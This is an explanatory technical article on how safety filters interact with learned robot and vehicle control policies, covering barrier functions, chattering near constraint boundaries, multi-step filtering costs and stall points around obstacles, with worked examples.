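# Conflicting objectives between a learned control policy and a safety filter

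## What are a learned policy and a safety filter each trying to do?

A learned control policy is a rule that chooses a machine's actions, such as the steering of a car or the motor torques of a walking robot. Engineers train it instead of writing it by hand. A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine. It checks each action the policy proposes, passes the safe ones and replaces the rest. The proposed action is the one that leaves the policy, the executed action is the one that reaches the machine, and the correction is the difference between them.

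Engineers add safety filters because learned policies are hard to certify. As Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, much of a learned controller is a black box, so its safety is hard to prove mathematically. A filter can supply the missing guarantee, but combining a good policy with a correct filter sometimes produces a machine that shakes, stalls, learns slowly or does its task badly. Most of these problems arise because the policy and the filter optimise different quantities.

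### The policy's objective

The state of a system is the set of quantities that is enough to predict what it will do next. For a car heading straight at a wall, these are its speed and its distance to the wall. An action is what the machine can change immediately in each control cycle, which for the car is its acceleration. After each action, the system moves to a new state and the policy receives a reward, a number the designer uses to score progress on the task, such as metres covered minus a small penalty for energy used.

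The policy's training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, so a policy can do better by giving up reward now to collect more later.

Reinforcement learning methods raise the return by trial and error. The policy acts, and the training algorithm records the rewards and adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with high returns more likely. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that most algorithms for continuous control train two functions together. A critic estimates the return that follows an action, and the algorithm shifts the policy (the "actor")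 towards actions that the critic scores higher.

Designers often build safety into the reward by subtracting a large amount for a crash. But training maximises the average return over many runs, and a rare crash may lower that average less than the caution needed to prevent it. Constrained reinforcement learning also caps the expected penalty for failures. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that this is still a cap on an average, which generally permits failures on individual runs. Many such methods also accept violations during training, because the policy learns from them. That may be acceptable for a simulated robot but not for a car among pedestrians, and for such systems the paper requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

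### The filter's objective

A filter treats safety as a condition that every executed action must meet. Among the actions that meet it, the usual filter selects the one closest to the proposal. Given the present state s and a proposed action a_proposed, it solves this problem:

minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖²  
subject to a being safe in state s

The double bars denote the distance between two actions, so the solution is the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which is the proposal's projection onto the set of safe actions. If the proposed action is already safe, the solution is the proposal and the correction is zero.

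Set beside it, the policy's problem looks like this:

maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …  
over all policies

The filter's optimization problem does not include reward, so a correction of 1 m/s² gets the same penalty whether it delays a delivery by a tenth of a second or turns a drone away from its destination. The squared distance is a proxy for how much the filter disturbs the task, and it is a fair one only where a small change in action causes a small change in return.

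The two problems also differ in their time horizon. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes an ideal filter that minimizes the total correction over the whole future while keeping the system safe throughout. The paper explains that engineers can rarely implement this filter because it needs every future proposed action in advance, and a human operator or a policy that is still exploring proposes actions only one at a time. Working filters therefore minimize only the correction at the current step.

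### Why avoiding collision now is not enough

The projection does not define "safe in state s." For any machine with inertia, a safe action must do more than avoid a collision at the next step.

If the car is at distance d from the wall, moving towards it at speed v with maximum braking b, it can stop in time only if d is at least v²/(2b). At 4 m/s with maximum braking of 2 m/s², it needs 4 m. If it is only 3 m from the wall at that speed, it hasn't hit anything yet, but a crash is unavoidable, and full braking would only reduce the impact speed to 2 m/s. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that break no constraint today can lead to states where failure is unavoidable.

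Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that is not itself a failure. The safe set, which is usually smaller, contains only states from which some sequence of allowed actions avoids failure for ever. Its main property is control invariance, meaning that from any state in the set, some allowed action keeps the system in it. An action is safe if it leaves the system inside the safe set.

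For the car, one number tells whether a state belongs:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Here, h is the distance left over after an emergency stop. Full braking stops the car in time if and only if h is zero or more.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) works through the same case for a point mass and shows two problems with using distance alone in place of h. If the mass is still moving when the distance reaches zero, its limited brakes cannot stop it in time. Also, the distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the acceleration does not appear in that rate, so limiting it does not directly limit the action. Subtracting the stopping distance fixes both problems. *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) applies the stopping-distance idea repeatedly to handle machines with more layers of inertia, where the actuator sets only the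 rate at which acceleration changes.

### From spare distance to a limit on acceleration

The car's h is an example of a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and whose rate of decrease the filter limits. The standard limit is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

with α a positive constant. The spare distance may shrink, but only in proportion to what remains, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. It follows that h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), a curve that approaches zero without crossing it. Wabersich and colleagues compare the effect to braking. In a simulation in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026), a baseline policy would drive an object into a wall; with the barrier condition in force, the object instead settles towards a chosen safe distance, and h decays exponentially.

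To turn the condition into a limit on the car's acceleration u, differentiate h. The distance d falls at rate v, and v changes at rate u, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/b)u

Putting this into the barrier condition gives −v − (v/b)u ≥ −αh, and solving for u while the car is moving towards the wall gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

Suppose α is 1 per second and the policy proposes to speed up at 1 m/s². For a car doing 4 m/s, the filter's answer depends on where the car is:

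| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Limit on u | Executed action | Size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 m | +1 m/s² | +1 m/s² | 0 |
| 8 m | 4 m | 0 | 0 | 1 m/s² |
| 6 m | 2 m | −1 m/s² | −1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

As long as h is non-negative, αh/v is too, so the limit never requires more than full braking and a safe action always exists. An engineer has to prove this before calling a function a valid CBF. The engineer also has to tune α, which determines how early braking begins, and setting it higher or lower has drawbacks either way.

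With a single action variable, the projection is the lower of the proposed action and the limit. For machines with several actuators, *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit formula for the solution when there are no actuator limits. The correction is zero if the proposed action already meets the barrier condition. Otherwise, it changes the action in the direction that raises h most effectively, by just enough to meet the condition.

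### Three families of filter

In the table's third row, the barrier filter makes the car brake even though it has 2 m to spare. A least-restrictive filter would wait, because it changes an action only if that action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Oh and colleagues define such a filter by two requirements: the executed action is always safe, and it equals the proposed action whenever the proposed action is safe. For the car, this filter would allow any action until h reaches zero and then brake fully. The barrier filter protects the same set of states in this example but allows fewer actions inside it.

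A useful filter also needs a large safe set. Hsu and colleagues point out that finding some safe set is easy, since a robot that never moves will not hit anything in a static room. But that robot does nothing useful. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that failed to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The three main families of filters differ in how they get a large safe set and when they compute it.

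Reachability filters do nearly all of their computation in advance. For every state, an algorithm works out how close the system would come to failure if it took the best possible actions from then on, against the worst disturbances the designer allows for. It stores the results as a value function V, usually on a grid. The states where V is non-negative form the largest safe set. At each step, the filter only evaluates V at the state the proposed action would produce, and switches to the safest available action if V is negative there. This is the least-restrictive filter, up to numerical error. However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the resulting filters don't guarantee safety unless something else checks them.

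A barrier-function filter needs a formula for h before deployment, and a proof that some allowed action always satisfies the barrier condition. Each step then takes little computation, because for most mechanical systems the condition is linear in the action and the projection becomes a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. Finding h is harder, because no general method exists for complicated machines with limited actuators. The functions that engineers do find often describe a safe set much smaller than the largest possible one.

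Predictive safety filters do most of their computation while the machine runs. Offline, the engineer supplies a model of the system and a small terminal set of states in which the machine can certainly remain safe, such as those where it stands still. At every step, a solver looks for a trajectory that begins with an action as close as possible to the policy's proposed one, breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal set within N steps. The machine executes only the first action, and the solver starts again from the new state. If the model is right, a safe plan always remains available, because the previous plan, minus the step just taken and plus one more step inside the terminal set, is still valid. The machine never has to complete the plan. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, recommend the approach for high-dimensional systems,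 where safety can't be computed for all states ahead of time but a solver can establish it for the current state. When the model is imperfect, they plan with a known bound on its error.

Wabersich and colleagues ran all three filters on a simulated inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod, with its lean limited to 0.3 radians. For six seconds the proposed torque alternated between its two extremes, so every filter had to intervene. The reachability computation took about a minute on a laptop and gave a large safe set, but the torque sometimes switched abruptly. The barrier filter's corrections were smooth, but its safe set was notably smaller. A predictive filter planning 20 steps ahead changed the proposals least, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation. The same filter did worst of all when it planned only two steps ahead. The pendulum is one small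 system, but the trade-offs have lasted. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, still list dimensionality as the obstacle for reachability and constructing h as the obstacle for barrier functions.

### Why engineers build the two parts separately

None of these filters needs the policy's reward function, its training data, or an account of how it works. Hsu and colleagues prove in general that if the system starts in a state the filter certifies, it stays safe under every possible task policy. This holds because the filter executes an action only if a known fallback, such as braking, would still work afterwards. The policy can therefore be badly trained, or even adversarial, without affecting the proof. The guarantee applies only when the machine behaves as modeled and disturbances stay within the range the designer assumed.

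One filter can serve many policies, and a team can retrain or replace a policy without redoing the safety argument. A filter can also work with a human operator instead of a learned policy. Wabersich and colleagues describe a barrier filter that keeps a racing drone inside a permitted area while a human pilot flies it at 100 km/h. During training, a filter lets a policy experiment on real hardware without damaging it. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles to show that an automated car is acceptably safe through road testing alone. They see filters as a possible route to meeting industrial safety standards because a proof about the filter does not need to cover every situation the policy might mishandle.

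In principle, separating the learned policy from the safety filter need not reduce performance. Hsu and colleagues show that with a least-restrictive filter, the best policy for the filtered system performs as well as the best safe policy. They add that nobody can compute such a filter for most robots of practical interest. The result also applies only to the best policy for the system with its filter, and a policy trained without the filter may not be that policy.

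Designing the policy and the filter separately can therefore create several mismatches. A policy trained without the filter gets no training signal to avoid actions that the filter will override. Oh and colleagues note that it may keep proposing them, so that control alternates rapidly between the two (chattering). The filter contains no description of the task. In Jun and Joa's parking simulations, a predictive filter that followed only the policy's preferred manoeuvre did not reach a parking space in any of 50 layouts where a wall blocked that manoeuvre. In the run they illustrate, the car stopped safely near the wall but never parked. Mestres and colleagues study such stopping points mathematically and call them undesired equilibria. The projection also counts only the present correction, not later ones. On the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues computed what the ideal filter would have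 done with all the proposals known in advance. It overrode the torque for the first 1.8 seconds and then let every remaining proposal through unchanged, with a far smaller total correction than any of the filters that worked step by step.

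## Why does a filtered system oscillate near the limit?

In a simple example, a machine moves along a line in steps and must not pass position 9.5. It starts at 8, and its policy always proposes +1 because the reward lies further along. The first step brings it to 9. Another +1 would take it to 10, so the filter has to substitute a different action, and the machine's behaviour from then on depends on that substitute.

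Some filters switch to a fixed fallback that moves the machine away from the limit as fast as possible, which is −1 in this example. This moves the machine from 9 back to 8, where +1 is safe again, so the filter allows the next proposal and the cycle repeats. A projecting filter, like the ones in the previous section, instead executes the safe action nearest to the proposal, which is +0.5 at position 9 and 0 at 9.5.

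| Step | Switching: position | Executed | Correction | Projecting: position | Executed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +1 | 0 | 8 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 2 | 9 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | +1 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | −1 | 2 | 9.5 | 0 | 1 |

The left half of the table shows the simplest form of chattering. Both components work as designed, but the machine alternates between 8 and 9 indefinitely.

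### Switching and projecting filters

Cao and colleagues observe that most filters still switch to the fallback by a yes-or-no rule, because researchers have worked mostly on detecting danger and choosing the fallback, and little on how the filter takes over. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses such a rule on a humanoid robot. When the estimated safety of a velocity command falls below a threshold, a separate safety policy supplies the command instead. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) abandons the rule because of jittering. For a block-stacking task, its filter draws 200 candidate actions and, from those it scores as safe, executes the one closest to the proposed action.

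Two experiments compare the approaches directly. In *Safety with Agency*, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025) put 83 people in a racing simulator with a switching filter, a projecting filter or no filter. The projecting filter intervened for more of the session than the switching filter (30.3% of the time against 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). The car also jerked less, and drivers felt more in control. The two filters did not differ significantly in how often the car crashed or left the track. The "policy" here was a human, but the projecting filter's more frequent, smaller corrections match the pattern in the table.

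*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) compares the two filters on learned policies that act from camera images. In a simulated driving task, the average correction was 45% smaller with projection than with switching, and neither filter allowed a collision in 100 runs. In a second task, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. With no filter, the arm succeeded in 38% of trials and spilled in the rest. The switching filter prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm stalled in the other trials. With the projecting filter, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials.

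That gain depended on the shape of the barrier function. Nakamura and colleagues had learned the function from images that people labelled only as failure or no failure, and a function fitted to such labels tends to stay flat and then drop suddenly at the edge. A projecting filter then has no signal that the limit is near until the last moment, so it behaves much like a switch. When they left out the training term that smooths the function, the reduction in the simulated corrections shrank from 45% to 13%, and the figure for the arm returned to 38%.

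### Why projecting filters chatter on real machines

The machine on the line stops as soon as it receives the action 0, and its filter predicts exactly where each action leads. Real machines have momentum, and their filters run at intervals and use slightly inaccurate models.

In theory, a least-restrictive filter takes over exactly at the edge of the safe set. But the machine keeps executing its last action between updates, so it can be just inside the edge at one update and outside it at the next, when no action can save it. Engineers usually add a hand-tuned margin to prevent this. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) instead computes every state from which the worst possible action could take the machine out of the safe set within one interval, and has the filter take over there. In a simulated run with updates every 0.2 seconds, a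 small vehicle hit an obstacle when the filter took over at the edge, and cleared it when the filter took over earlier. Taking over earlier prevents the late reaction, but the filter still switches, so it can still chatter along the new boundary.

Momentum causes a subtler problem for barrier filters. The car in the previous section had the barrier condition −v − (v/b)u ≥ −αh. When the car stands still, v is zero and the condition no longer depends on the acceleration u, so the filter passes any proposal, even if the car is already touching the wall. A moment later the car is moving, the condition depends on u again, and the filter requires hard braking.

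Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, analyse this gap for a machine whose action sets its acceleration, using the barrier function

h = 1 − x² − 2v²

The safe set is an ellipse in position x and velocity v. Differentiating h and limiting its rate of decrease to 2h gives the condition

−2xv − 4vu ≥ −2h

An action that meets it exists everywhere in the safe set, since u = −x/2 makes the left-hand side zero. But suppose the machine is at rest at x = 1, on the very edge, the policy always proposes +1, and the filter updates every 0.1 seconds. Working through the condition step by step gives:

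| Time | Position | Velocity | What the filter allows | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.000 | 0 | anything | +1 |
| 0.1 s | 1.005 | +0.100 | −0.65 or less | −0.65 |
| 0.2 s | 1.012 | +0.035 | −0.88 or less | −0.88 |
| 0.3 s | 1.011 | −0.053 | −0.25 or more | +1 |
| 0.4 s | 1.010 | +0.047 | −0.78 or less | −0.78 |
| 0.5 s | 1.011 | −0.031 | −0.11 or more | +1 |

The executed action switches between full acceleration and braking, and the machine stays slightly outside the safe set throughout. The projection in each row is correct for the instant when the filter computed it.

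Faster updates shrink the excursions but do not necessarily stop the flipping. Brunke and colleagues simulated this barrier at 10,000 updates a second, and the system still chattered and left the safe set. They also show that the problem extends beyond this ellipse. If the action always pushes the state in the same direction, as acceleration does here, any bounded safe set described by one smooth function contains states where the action drops out of the condition. They therefore use two barrier functions that fail at different states. In the simulation, these describe two larger ellipses, centred at velocities of −1.27 and +1.33, and the new safe set is their overlap. The action drops out of each function's condition only at the central velocity of its ellipse, and the overlap contains neither velocity. This change eliminated the chattering but made the safe set somewhat smaller.

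The effect is easy to produce in hardware. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) flew a small drone above a floor with a policy that commanded 5% of the drone's weight less thrust than it needed to hover. Near the edge of the safe set, the filtered thrust swung rapidly between 14% of the weight below hovering thrust and 37% above it, and the drone left the set. Adding a term to the filter's cost that pulls the action towards hovering thrust wherever the action has little influence on h reduced the swings to about 2% of the weight, and the drone stayed inside. Replacing the ellipse with five flat boundaries also ended the chattering, but excluded a large part of the original safe set.

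Predictive safety filters, which need no barrier function, also chatter. The standard version plans many steps ahead to check safety, but its cost function counts only the correction at the present step. It therefore lets the policy drive up to the limit at full speed, makes one large correction, and passes the next proposal as soon as that is safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues simulated a pole balanced on a cart with a deliberately accurate model and still found chattering, so it can start without model error. Model error can keep it going, however. If the machine ends up a little short of where the filter predicted, the policy has room to push toward the limit again. If it ends up too far along, the next correction has to be larger.

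Chattering probably wears out motors, and it can also compromise safety. Engineers usually fit a model to recorded motion and take the largest prediction error they observe as the bound on model error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recorded their drone's response to smooth back-and-forth reference motions of various speeds and sizes. A filter that reverses its commands many times a second can push the machine into conditions those recordings did not cover. The real error may then exceed the bound, in which case the proof that the machine stays within its limits no longer applies.

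### Smoothing the takeover

One response is to make the takeover gradual. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that even a projecting filter changes its rule abruptly at the moment it becomes active, and replaces the projection with a smooth blend of the normal and the safe action. Cao and colleagues blend as well:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

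The weight λ depends on the state and rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. Suppose λ rises evenly from 0 at position 8 to 1 at the limit of 9.5, the proposed action is +1, and the safe action is −1. The machine then visits 8, 9, 8.67 and 8.78 and settles at 8.75. The oscillation dies out, but the machine stops halfway to a limit it could safely have reached. A steeper λ would bring it closer, but if λ is steep enough, the chattering returns.

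### Counting the next M corrections

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues took a different route in 2023. They kept the predictive filter's constraints and changed only its cost, so that it counts the next M corrections instead of one:

minimise w(0)‖a₀ − p₀‖² + w(1)‖a₁ − p₁‖² + … + w(M−1)‖a_{M−1} − p_{M−1}‖²

Here a₀, a₁, … are the actions in the filter's safe plan, p₀, p₁, … are the policy's proposals at the same steps, and w(j) is the weight on the correction j steps ahead. With M = 1 this is the standard filter. With a larger M, the objective also penalizes the later braking in a plan that drives up to the limit and then brakes hard, so the filter tends to start slowing the machine earlier.

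The filter simulates the policy's future proposals. It feeds the current state to the policy, applies the resulting action to the model, feeds the predicted state back to the policy, and repeats this M times. This works for any policy a computer can run, including a neural network that nobody understands, but not for a human pilot. The simulation is approximate because it ignores the filter's own interventions, which move the real machine away from the predicted states. The weights decrease with j to allow for this. The experiments used w(j) = 0.85^j, which gives the tenth correction 23% of the weight of the first.

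The new cost leaves the constraints unchanged, and they alone determine which plans are valid, so the standard filter's guarantee of a safe plan still holds. If the predicted proposals are wrong, the filter picks a worse plan from the same set of safe plans.

Researchers had described chattering only in words until Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues proposed measuring it by how fast the executed action changes over a run and by the largest single correction. They also recorded the overall size of the corrections and the number of steps where the correction exceeded 10% of the executed action. They then flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, on a path that swung 1.5 m to either side while the filter held it within 0.75 m. The action was a target position, so the corrections are in metres.

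| Average over five flights | M = 1 | M = 1 with penalty on input changes | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of the action (m/s) | 30.3 | 15.9 | 23.2 | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Overall size of corrections (m) | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction (m) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Corrected steps, out of 497 | 76 | 299 | 81 | 175 | 194 |

With M = 10, the drone's peak-to-peak oscillation near the limit fell from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The number of corrected steps rose from 76 to 194, so the filter would have seemed worse if judged by how often it intervenes. The drone used a conventional controller, but the cart-and-pole simulations also included two policies trained by reinforcement learning. In those simulations, the rate of change of the action fell by up to 73%. Solving the problem with M = 10 took about 60% longer.

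The second column of the table shows an alternative, a penalty on changes in the action, which an earlier filter for miniature racing cars had used. It reduces chattering, but it also penalises rapid changes that a policy makes for good reasons far from any limit. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the simulated cart follow a fast, entirely safe path, the filters without the penalty did not intervene, while the penalised one pulled the cart well off the path. On the drone, the penalised filter corrected 299 of 497 steps and still did worse than M = 10 on every measure. A fixed cap on how much the action may change per step needs careful tuning and does not prevent oscillations smaller than the cap.

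Safety filters that look several steps ahead are no longer unusual. The predictive filter that Jun and Joa tested in 2026 follows the policy's predicted trajectories over 10 or 20 steps, or one to two seconds. Engineers can also train the policy to need fewer corrections, which reduced chattering in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024).

### The smallest correction now and the smallest total

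Looking ahead helps partly because several small corrections have a smaller sum of squares than one large correction. Suppose that over the next four steps the filter must take 4 m/s off the speed the policy would otherwise reach. A filter that minimises only the present correction does nothing for three steps, because each proposal is still safe, and then makes one correction of 4 m/s. The sum of squared corrections is 16. Four corrections of 1 m/s would have reduced it to 4.

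The gap in this example comes from squaring, since the unsquared sizes add up to 4 either way. Squaring is reasonable if one hard jolt is worse for the machine or its task than four gentle ones. On real machines, acting early can also reduce the unsquared total. For example, a drone that turns slightly while an obstacle is still far away may never have to brake for it.

A multi-step filter can reduce the total correction in this way only within its horizon, and a longer horizon requires more computation at every update. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) moves most of that computation offline. It defines V(x) as the smallest total of squared corrections, from state x onwards, achievable by any sequence of actions that meets the barrier condition at every step. In the example, V is 4 at the start. With V available, the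 filter could look only one step ahead and still account for all later corrections.

The test of an action is its Bellman residual:

residual = V(next state) − V(present state) + squared correction now

The residual is zero for the best action and zero or more for any other allowed action. In the example, a correction of 1 leaves three more corrections of 1, so the residual is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. If the filter passes the first proposal unchanged, the best remaining plan is three corrections of 4/3, with a total cost of 5.33, and the residual is 5.33 − 4 + 0 = 1.33. A filter that minimises only the present correction does not account for this added cost, which comes from the larger corrections needed later.

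Computing V exactly is usually too hard, so Autenrieb and colleagues train a neural network W to approximate it. At each step, their filter solves this problem:

minimise ½‖a − a_proposed‖² + (λ/2)δ²  
subject to a meeting the barrier condition  
and W(next state) − W(present state) + ‖a − a_proposed‖² ≤ η + δ, with δ ≥ 0

The tolerance η is the largest residual the filter accepts without penalty. The slack δ is the amount by which the residual exceeds η, and λ is now the fixed weight on that slack rather than a blending weight. With W equal to V, η = 0 and λ = 20, passing the first proposal in the example incurs a penalty of 17.8, while correcting it by 1 incurs a penalty of 0.5. The total penalty is lowest at a correction of about 0.8, because allowing a little slack makes the change smaller now.

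The barrier condition is hard, while the learned condition can always be met by making δ large enough. The network therefore cannot change which actions are allowed, however wrong it is. The filter has a solution exactly when the ordinary barrier filter has one, and it keeps the system in the safe set under the same assumptions about the model. A badly trained network can only cause unnecessary or badly timed corrections.

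Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated drone flying to a goal past two spherical obstacles. They trained the network on 7,619 examples and evaluated it from 100 new starting states for 90 steps each.

| Filter | Mean total of squared corrections | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Learned future cost | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
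| Predictive filter, 15 steps | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned filter cut the total by 49.5% and beat the ordinary filter from all 100 starts. Two more networks, trained from different random initialisations, gave reductions of 50.6% and 49.2%. A filter built on the task's value function saved only 5.8%. The 15-step predictive filter did better than the learned filter, but the learned filter achieved most of the same saving with about an eighth of the computation. All the filters brought the drone safely to its goal.

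In one run, the learned filter intervenes earlier than the ordinary filter but changes the drone's actions less overall. The drone starts at rest, 14 m from the goal. Its first proposed action meets the barrier condition, so the ordinary filter passes it, but the learned filter modifies it, with a squared change of 0.72. Over the whole flight, the squared changes total 93.6 for the learned filter and 218.0 for the ordinary filter. The drone's smallest clearance from an obstacle also increases, from about 6 cm with the ordinary filter to 22 cm with the learned one.

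These results are for total correction, which is related to chattering but distinct from it. The largest squared correction in that run fell from about 14.0 to 10.6, a smaller improvement than in the total, and the experiment did not measure how fast the action changed. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, and the controller was a fixed formula, not a learned policy. Since V is defined for one controller, a team that retrains its policy would probably have to retrain W too, and would lose some of the independence that made separate filters attractive.

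The filter also does not always pass safe actions unchanged. The first action in the drone's flight was safe, but the filter altered it because of a learned prediction about later corrections. If the prediction is good, the policy keeps more control over the whole flight, but a poor prediction takes away some of that control where the policy's actions were already safe.

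## When does filtering leave the system stuck short of its goal?

A filtered machine can come to rest short of its goal and stay there, even if its policy would reach the goal from every starting state without the filter. Engineers call such a policy globally stabilising, and can prove that many simple controllers have this property. But the proof applies only when the machine takes the policy's own actions, and a filter replaces some of them.

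Mestres and colleagues add a projecting barrier filter to a globally stabilising policy whose goal lies inside the safe set. They find that the machine can then fail to reach the goal by stopping at an undesired equilibrium, circling forever, or drifting away without limit. It stays in the safe set in all three cases.

### Where the machine stops

Suppose the filtered machine is at rest in some state s*. If the filter is passing the policy's action unchanged, s* must be the goal, because the machine rests only there without a filter. At any other resting state, the filter must be changing the action. A projecting filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, so the condition holds with equality, dh/dt = −αh. At rest dh/dt is zero, so h must also be zero, which means the machine has stopped on the boundary of the safe set.

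For it to stay there, the policy's push and the filter's correction must cancel. Mestres and colleagues give the full condition as

h(s*) = 0  
F(s*) = δ g G⁻¹ gᵀ ∇h(s*), with δ < 0

Here F(s) is the motion of the state under the policy alone. The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, which on the boundary is straight into the safe set. The matrix g translates actions into motion, and G holds the weights the filter uses to measure the size of a correction. A correction moves the state in the direction g G⁻¹ gᵀ ∇h, and because δ is negative, the policy's motion points in exactly the opposite direction.

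If the policy commands velocity directly and the filter uses the ordinary squared distance, the condition reduces to F = δ∇h. The machine stops where the policy drives it perpendicularly into the boundary. At any other angle, the filter leaves some motion along the boundary, so the machine slides along it.

The constant α does not appear in the condition because it only multiplies h, which is zero on the boundary. Retuning α therefore will not move the point where a robot stalls beside an obstacle, and affects only how fast the robot settles onto the boundary. Changing the barrier function does not change the number or location of the undesired equilibria either. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) prove in *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* that the gradients of any two suitable barrier functions for the same safe set point the same way on its boundary and differ only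 in length, which a different δ compensates for. Within a broad class of barrier functions, whether an equilibrium attracts nearby states also stays the same.

### A disc between the machine and its goal

Let a machine move in a plane, with distances in metres, and let the policy set its velocity. The goal is the origin. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0), and the policy is

velocity = (−x, −ky)

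where the positive number k sets how strongly the policy removes a sideways offset. Without the disc, both coordinates shrink to zero from any start. The barrier function is h = (x − 3)² + y² − 1.

At (4, 0), on the far side of the disc from the goal, the policy outputs (−4, 0). This points straight at the disc's centre, so the filter cancels it entirely and the machine stops. At (2, 0), on the near side, the policy moves the machine away from the disc, so the filter does nothing.

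What happens close to (4, 0) depends on k. Describe a point on the disc's edge by its angle θ around the centre, so that its position is (3 + cos θ, sin θ). The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the disc and leaves the part along the edge. Multiplying the policy's velocity by the direction of the edge, (−sin θ, cos θ), gives

dθ/dt = (3 + cos θ) sin θ − k sin θ cos θ = sin θ × (3 − (k − 1) cos θ)

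For small angles, this is approximately (4 − k)θ. With k = 1, a small angle grows at three times its own size per second. The machine slides round the disc to about 109 degrees, where the policy stops pushing inwards, and then runs straight to the goal. With k = 5, a small angle shrinks, and the machine slides back to (4, 0) and stays there.

The other equilibria are the angles where the bracket is zero, so cos θ = 3/(k − 1). This has no solution for k below 4. For k = 5, cos θ = 3/4, so the equilibria are about 41.4 degrees either side of the axis.

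| Equilibrium for k = 5 | Angle | Policy proposes | Correction | Small displacement along the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0° | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | shrinks at rate 1 |
| (3.75, 0.66) | 41.4° | (−3.75, −3.31) | (3.75, 3.31) | grows at rate 1.75 |
| (3.75, −0.66) | −41.4° | (−3.75, 3.31) | (3.75, −3.31) | grows at rate 1.75 |

The lower two rows list saddle points, which the machine approaches from outside the disc but slides away from along the disc's edge. They divide the starting points that lead to (4, 0) from those that lead past the disc.

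Machines that start far away can still get stuck in the trap at (4, 0). Without a filter, this policy removes the sideways offset five times as fast as the forward distance, so its paths bend towards the axis early and then run along it into the disc. If the filter acts only very close to the disc's edge, every machine that starts on the line x = 6 within 6.9 m of the axis gets stuck behind the disc, which is 2 m wide. For example, a machine starting at (6, 6) meets the disc inside the 41-degree arc and stops for good, while one starting at (6, 8) meets it at about 46 degrees and reaches the goal.

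### Counting the equilibria

Mestres and colleagues prove that, for a single bounded obstacle in a plane, the number of undesired equilibria, n, is odd. If each equilibrium is either a saddle or stable, then (n + 1)/2 are saddles and (n − 1)/2 are stable. The disc with k = 5 has two saddles and one stable equilibrium. With k = 1, its only undesired equilibrium is a saddle.

In general, no choice of policy can eliminate every point where the machine stalls. The paper draws on a 1987 result by the roboticist Daniel Koditschek, which implies that no continuous control rule can bring a machine safely to its goal from every starting point around a bounded obstacle. Some starting points lead past the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and those in between must lead somewhere other than the goal. At best, the only stall point is a single saddle. Only a vanishingly thin line of starting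 points leads exactly to it, and on a real machine any disturbance along the obstacle's edge ends the stall.

Even a saddle can delay the machine. With k = 1, a machine that touches the disc 1 mm off the axis takes 2.3 seconds to slide one radian around it. With k = 3.9, where (4, 0) is still a saddle, it takes about 56 seconds, and an operator might well conclude that it had stopped.

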